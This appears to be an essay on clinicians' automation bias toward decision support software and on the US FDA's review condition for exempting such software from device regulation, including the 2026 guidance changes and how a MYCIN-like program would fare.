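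Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

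*Black Box Warning* cites a study from patient care in which computers misread electrocardiograms as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the mistake in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clotting.

### What newer studies add

Most recent experiments concern programs that learn from examples. These programs have no rules for a physician to read, so developers often add a separate method that estimates afterwards what influenced the result. For an image, this method might produce a heatmap that colours the areas that seem to have mattered most. Unlike MYCIN's trace, which came from the code that produced the conclusion, a heatmap is an approximation and may misrepresent the calculation. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* warns that a plausible heatmap does not show that the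 reasoning behind it is faithful or prevent people from relying on it too much.

So if clinicians fail to catch a mistake with such an explanation, that does not show whether a readable rule would have helped them.

The newer studies better show how much trust and behaviour can differ. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, participants, most of them nurses, read short descriptions of patients and accepted or rejected a recommendation for each. On average they trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that clinicians may accept a recommendation because it sounds plausible, saves effort or is hard to check. A questionnaire about trust would have made these clinicians seem better at telling good advice from bad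 than their decisions showed.

Specialists behaved quite differently in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, in which Küper and colleagues (2025) gave 223 dermatologists right and wrong advice about images of skin lesions. The dermatologists relied more on the program's right advice than on its wrong advice, but they mostly kept to their own judgment. This protects patients if the program is bad, but it also wastes some of the help a good program could give.

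Clinicians' confidence is no better than their trust as a guide to a program's accuracy. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed autism correctly 62.5% of the time when a program suggested the right answer and 40.0% of the time when it suggested the wrong one. They tended to be more confident when the program was on (p = 0.058), but their confidence did not track its accuracy. The program supported clinicians before they reached a decision, which its developers might have expected to keep them more alert, but the study found the same pattern as with systems that gave no insight into their reasoning.

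Seeing the results of bad advice may not be enough for physicians to recognize it, either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom a program had wrongly sorted by how likely they were to respond to a drug. After each patient, the physicians could see whether the treatment had worked. This was enough information to discover that the sorting was meaningless, but they struggled to learn this. The researchers had not told them whether the program had been validated, and think the physicians probably assumed it had.

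*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies. In ten, clinicians relied on a program too much or showed related biases. In others, clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing a mistake, even when the program was performing about as well as they should have expected. Two studies found that adding explanations or integrating the program better into the clinic's work did not change how much clinicians relied on it.

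These experiments mainly varied whether the advice was right, not which explanation came with it. They are strong evidence that clinicians often follow wrong advice, but much weaker evidence on whether a good explanation would stop them. The two results in the review that found no effect are too little to settle that question.

### Which mistakes an explanation could expose

Wallis and Shortliffe wrote that a good explanation may persuade users that unexpected advice is appropriate. Whether an explanation makes users doubt advice that is unexpected because it is wrong probably depends on where the mistake is.

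Almost any physician could spot a mistyped answer in MYCIN's trace, but only one who knew the subject would spot an unsound rule. A justification might help a physician who knew less, if it was true. Neither the trace nor the justification would include an important fact that the program had never used, such as a disease that nobody had entered. The physician would have to notice the gap, as some of Suermondt and Cooper's participants perhaps did when they saw from the explanations how little ALARM's model covered.

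I therefore expect explanations to help more with some mistakes than with others, and an average across all of them could hide this. To test this properly, researchers would need to plant mistakes of each kind among correct recommendations, then give some physicians the advice alone, some the advice with a trace, and some the advice with a justification. They would also need to record the physicians' opinions before showing them the advice, as Suermondt and Cooper did. The thyroid review similarly recommends, for AI systems, recording the clinician's initial decision, the program's result and the final decision, and counting changes from right to wrong as well as corrections.

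The builders of MYCIN, NEOMYCIN, XPLAIN and ONCOCIN did not report a test like this. A realistic version would also let physicians ignore the explanations. Suermondt and Cooper wondered whether busy clinicians would ask for explanations or accept the computer's conclusions without question, especially if each explanation made them wait longer.

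## US device law: can the clinician review the basis of the advice?

US law gives software developers a reason to provide explanations, whether or not clinicians read them. A decision support program is not a medical device if it lets a health professional review the basis of its advice and meets three other conditions. Its developer then doesn't need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices.

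### "Competent human intervention"

Since 1976 the FDA has had to regulate products whose makers intend them to diagnose or treat disease, and these can include software. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* describes a draft policy on computer products that the agency published in 1987 and repeated in a second draft in 1989. It exempted four kinds of product from registration, listing and notification before sale:

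- general-purpose products
- products that licensed practitioners made for use in their own practice
- products for teaching and non-clinical research
- products that provided an "opportunity for competent human intervention"

Developers whose products left no room for such intervention had to notify the FDA before selling them.

MYCIN would seem to qualify for the last exemption, because the physician made the final decision. INTERNIST-I would seem to qualify too, even though it could announce a diagnosis without giving reasons, because the word "competent" describes the person who intervenes, not the information that person has. The Stanford group had wanted more in 1974, when they included enough explanation for the user to decide whether to follow the advice.

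The FDA withdrew the policy while it was still a draft. It gave notice of the withdrawal in January 2005 because it had decided that one policy could not cover such varied software, according to the Federal Register (2011), the US government's official journal. The FDA kept the principle that its oversight should depend mainly on the risk to the patient if the software fails (Federal Register, 2008).

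The idea of competent human intervention outlasted the policy. In *Genetic database software as medical devices*, Thorogood, Touré and colleagues (2018) connect this idea with a condition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and warn that opaque algorithms weaken the exception.

### The four conditions

Section 3060 of the Cures Act changed the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance now in force, quotes the four conditions that decision support software must meet to fall outside the definition. In paraphrase:

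1. *Data.* The developer does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. *Medical information.* The developer intends it to display, analyse or print information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines.
3. *Recommendations.* The developer intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
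4. *Review.* The developer intends it to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", and does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when making a decision about an individual patient.

The first two conditions separate finished results from raw measurements. A program that uses a potassium level from the patient's record can meet them, but a program that calculates the level from the laboratory instrument's signal is a device. Similarly, a single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern.

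The review condition resembles the Stanford group's requirement, but it concerns the developer's intention. Thorogood and colleagues explain that the FDA judges intention from labelling, advertising and other statements, and from the circumstances in which people use the product. Under this condition, a developer therefore has to design and describe the software as something a professional can check, but does not have to provide evidence that professionals check it.

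Congress also limited the exemption. The government can bring a program back under device law if it finds, after a public comment period, that the program is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The exemption excludes certain software for making and transfusing blood products, and this exclusion might cover a program like AIDA, the critiquing system for blood banks.

The warfarin alert could be a medical device under EU law but not under US law. Thorogood and colleagues describe a 2017 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications or excessive doses. The FDA, however, includes interaction warnings among its examples of software that can fall outside the US definition.

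### What the software should disclose

An FDA timeline lists drafts of the guidance from 2017 and 2019, a final version from September 2022, and a revision on January 6, 2026. The agency re-issued the revision on January 29 with a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the review condition in another way. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

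- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs, how to obtain that information, and why it is relevant
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the method, including the data they relied on and the results of clinical studies
- the facts about this patient that bear on the recommendation, including anything missing or unexpected

It should also identify its sources, for example by giving the date or version of a guideline. For drug interaction alerts, the FDA suggests a direct link to a trusted, current source.

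Two of the FDA's examples show how software can fail the review condition. One program suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developer discloses that it was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but not exactly which information it takes from the patient's record or which variables most influenced the result. The other program ranks treatments for depression. It shows the physician the patient information it used, but not the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or which studies best matched the patient.

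### Urgent decisions

The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the review condition, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis of the advice. It also expects automation bias to be worse when people have to act quickly. A program that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, however good its explanations are.

Two of the FDA's examples concern digoxin, a form of digitalis. A program that flags low potassium when a physician prescribes the drug can fall outside the definition of a device. A program that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote for patients at high risk is a device. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor did similar things, though it responded to toxicity by adjusting the dose. Since the FDA judges each software function separately, one part of such a program could be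 a device and the other not.

The boundary depends on whether the professional has time to consider the basis of the recommendation, not on a fixed number of hours. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March, an official explains that a program predicting a cardiovascular event within 24 hours fails the review condition, but that not every warning of harm within 24 hours does. Use in acute care does not automatically make a program a device either.

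### What changed in 2026

The conditions in the Act stayed the same, but the FDA interpreted them more generously. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare the new guidance with the 2022 version. The main differences are:

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single, specific recommendation | Device | Still fails the recommendation condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
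| A risk score for a disease | Fails the recommendation condition | The FDA will leave some of these alone under the same policy |
| Urgency | Counts under the recommendation condition | Counts only under the review condition |
| Account of the method | Extensive disclosure | Largely the same list, but a summary suited to the user may be enough |
| Patient information the software may use | What clinicians normally discuss | Also other information, if accepted sources support its relevance |

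The FDA also added advice to avoid information overload by putting the most relevant facts first and making further detail available. MYCIN's repeatable WHY command had worked similarly.

Failing urgent software under the review condition has a practical effect, although Gonzalez and Newberger see none because such software was already a device. It excludes the software from the new policy on single recommendations, which excuses only a failure of the recommendation condition. The program that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours might otherwise have escaped regulation as a single, clinically appropriate output, but it remains a device because it fails the review condition.

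Lawyers disagree about how much the revision matters. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while Gonzalez and Newberger consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA did not seek public comment first. Both descriptions are fair, because the review condition changed little, but a developer whose program gives one answer may now be able to sell it without FDA review.

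### A MYCIN-type program under the test

Suppose a developer released a program like MYCIN today, with current rules and drugs and the original WHY and HOW commands. It would probably meet the data condition, because someone in the laboratory examines the bacteria and the physician types in the result. It would fail that condition if it analyzed the microscope image itself. It would probably also meet the medical information condition, since cultures, allergies and the patient's age are ordinary clinical facts.

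The recommendation condition is harder to meet because MYCIN recommended one regimen, down to the milligram, which the FDA would regard as a specific treatment output. One of the agency's examples of software it will leave alone is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, but that policy applies only when a single option is clinically appropriate. The specialists in the meningitis evaluation disagreed with one another, so a developer could hardly claim that only one option was appropriate. The simplest solution would be to show a ranked list of regimens from the start, since the FDA accepts such lists and MYCIN could already produce alternatives on request.

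MYCIN's purpose could also make it fail the review condition, because some infections are urgent. The program would probably be a device when used for suspected bacterial meningitis, where treatment can't wait, but a physician with a stable patient might have time to go through the rules.

If the clinician has time to read it, a printed trace provides much of what the FDA wants, including which facts the program could not establish. The mammogram program provides far less.

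But the trace, like the depression program, gives no evidence for its rules. A physician can read Rule 037, for example, but cannot learn which studies support it, which patients they covered, or how often it is right. A trace without this justification would probably not satisfy the guidance. The developer would need to add sources and test results, and MYCIN's ten meningitis cases would be weak evidence for advice on other infections.

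A developer could reply that the Act refers only to the "basis" of a recommendation, and that the rules and the patient's facts are that basis. This argument is stronger if the system's users are specialists than if they are the clinicians MYCIN was intended for.

The FDA's idea of a basis also differs from what Clancey and Swartout meant by justification. A program could support the tetracycline rule by citing the drug's current label, which would show the physician that the rule has authority but not necessarily when to make an exception. XPLAIN had the opposite weakness, because it gave causal reasons for its dose reductions but no studies or results to back them. A physician needs both the evidence and the reason to decide whether to trust a rule and when to break it.

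ONCOCIN would meet the review condition more easily. One of the FDA's examples of acceptable software matches patients with kidney failure to treatments in published guidelines and shows how each patient fits the criteria. Physicians using ONCOCIN could likewise check a dose against the written protocol, usually in a non-emergency setting.

### A chance to review is not a review

The main objection to the test is that clinicians may not review the basis of the advice even when they can. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, argues that nominal human oversight is insufficient when clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, lack time to question the output, or receive too many recommendations. Most students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment accepted false alerts even though they had a chance to review the advice.

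In its 2008 proposal on systems that store and transfer data from medical devices, the FDA observed that when software takes over a manual task, users "tend to rely entirely on the technology".

In its current guidance, the FDA addresses this partly by keeping urgent software under regulation and considering how automated a program is. It also recommends presenting the basis for the advice in a usable form, and notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether they meet the review condition. When asked at the March briefing what kind of evidence would be enough, the official said the FDA had no specific recommendations but might request information on usability testing if it doubted that a program met the condition.

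This is only a partial answer, because extra time does not guarantee that clinicians will review the basis of the advice. The students in Lyell's study made their mistakes when there was no emergency. A usability test could show that physicians can find and understand the reasons for a recommendation, but not that they will look for them during a clinic. The FDA also does not routinely review software outside the device definition, so in most cases it would not check.

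Supporters of a narrower role for the FDA can reply that Congress asked for no more than this. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought that version already imposed conditions with arguably no basis in the statute. By the same reasoning, the FDA could not demand proof that clinicians review the advice. The agency has also long left electronic textbooks alone, although nobody checks whether physicians read them critically.

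The comparison with textbooks works best for programs that look things up, because a textbook does not apply its contents to a particular patient and display a dose. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has at times been too conservative about low-risk software, but they still warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients without proper validation. A physician who reads every rule may miss a fault that validation would have found.
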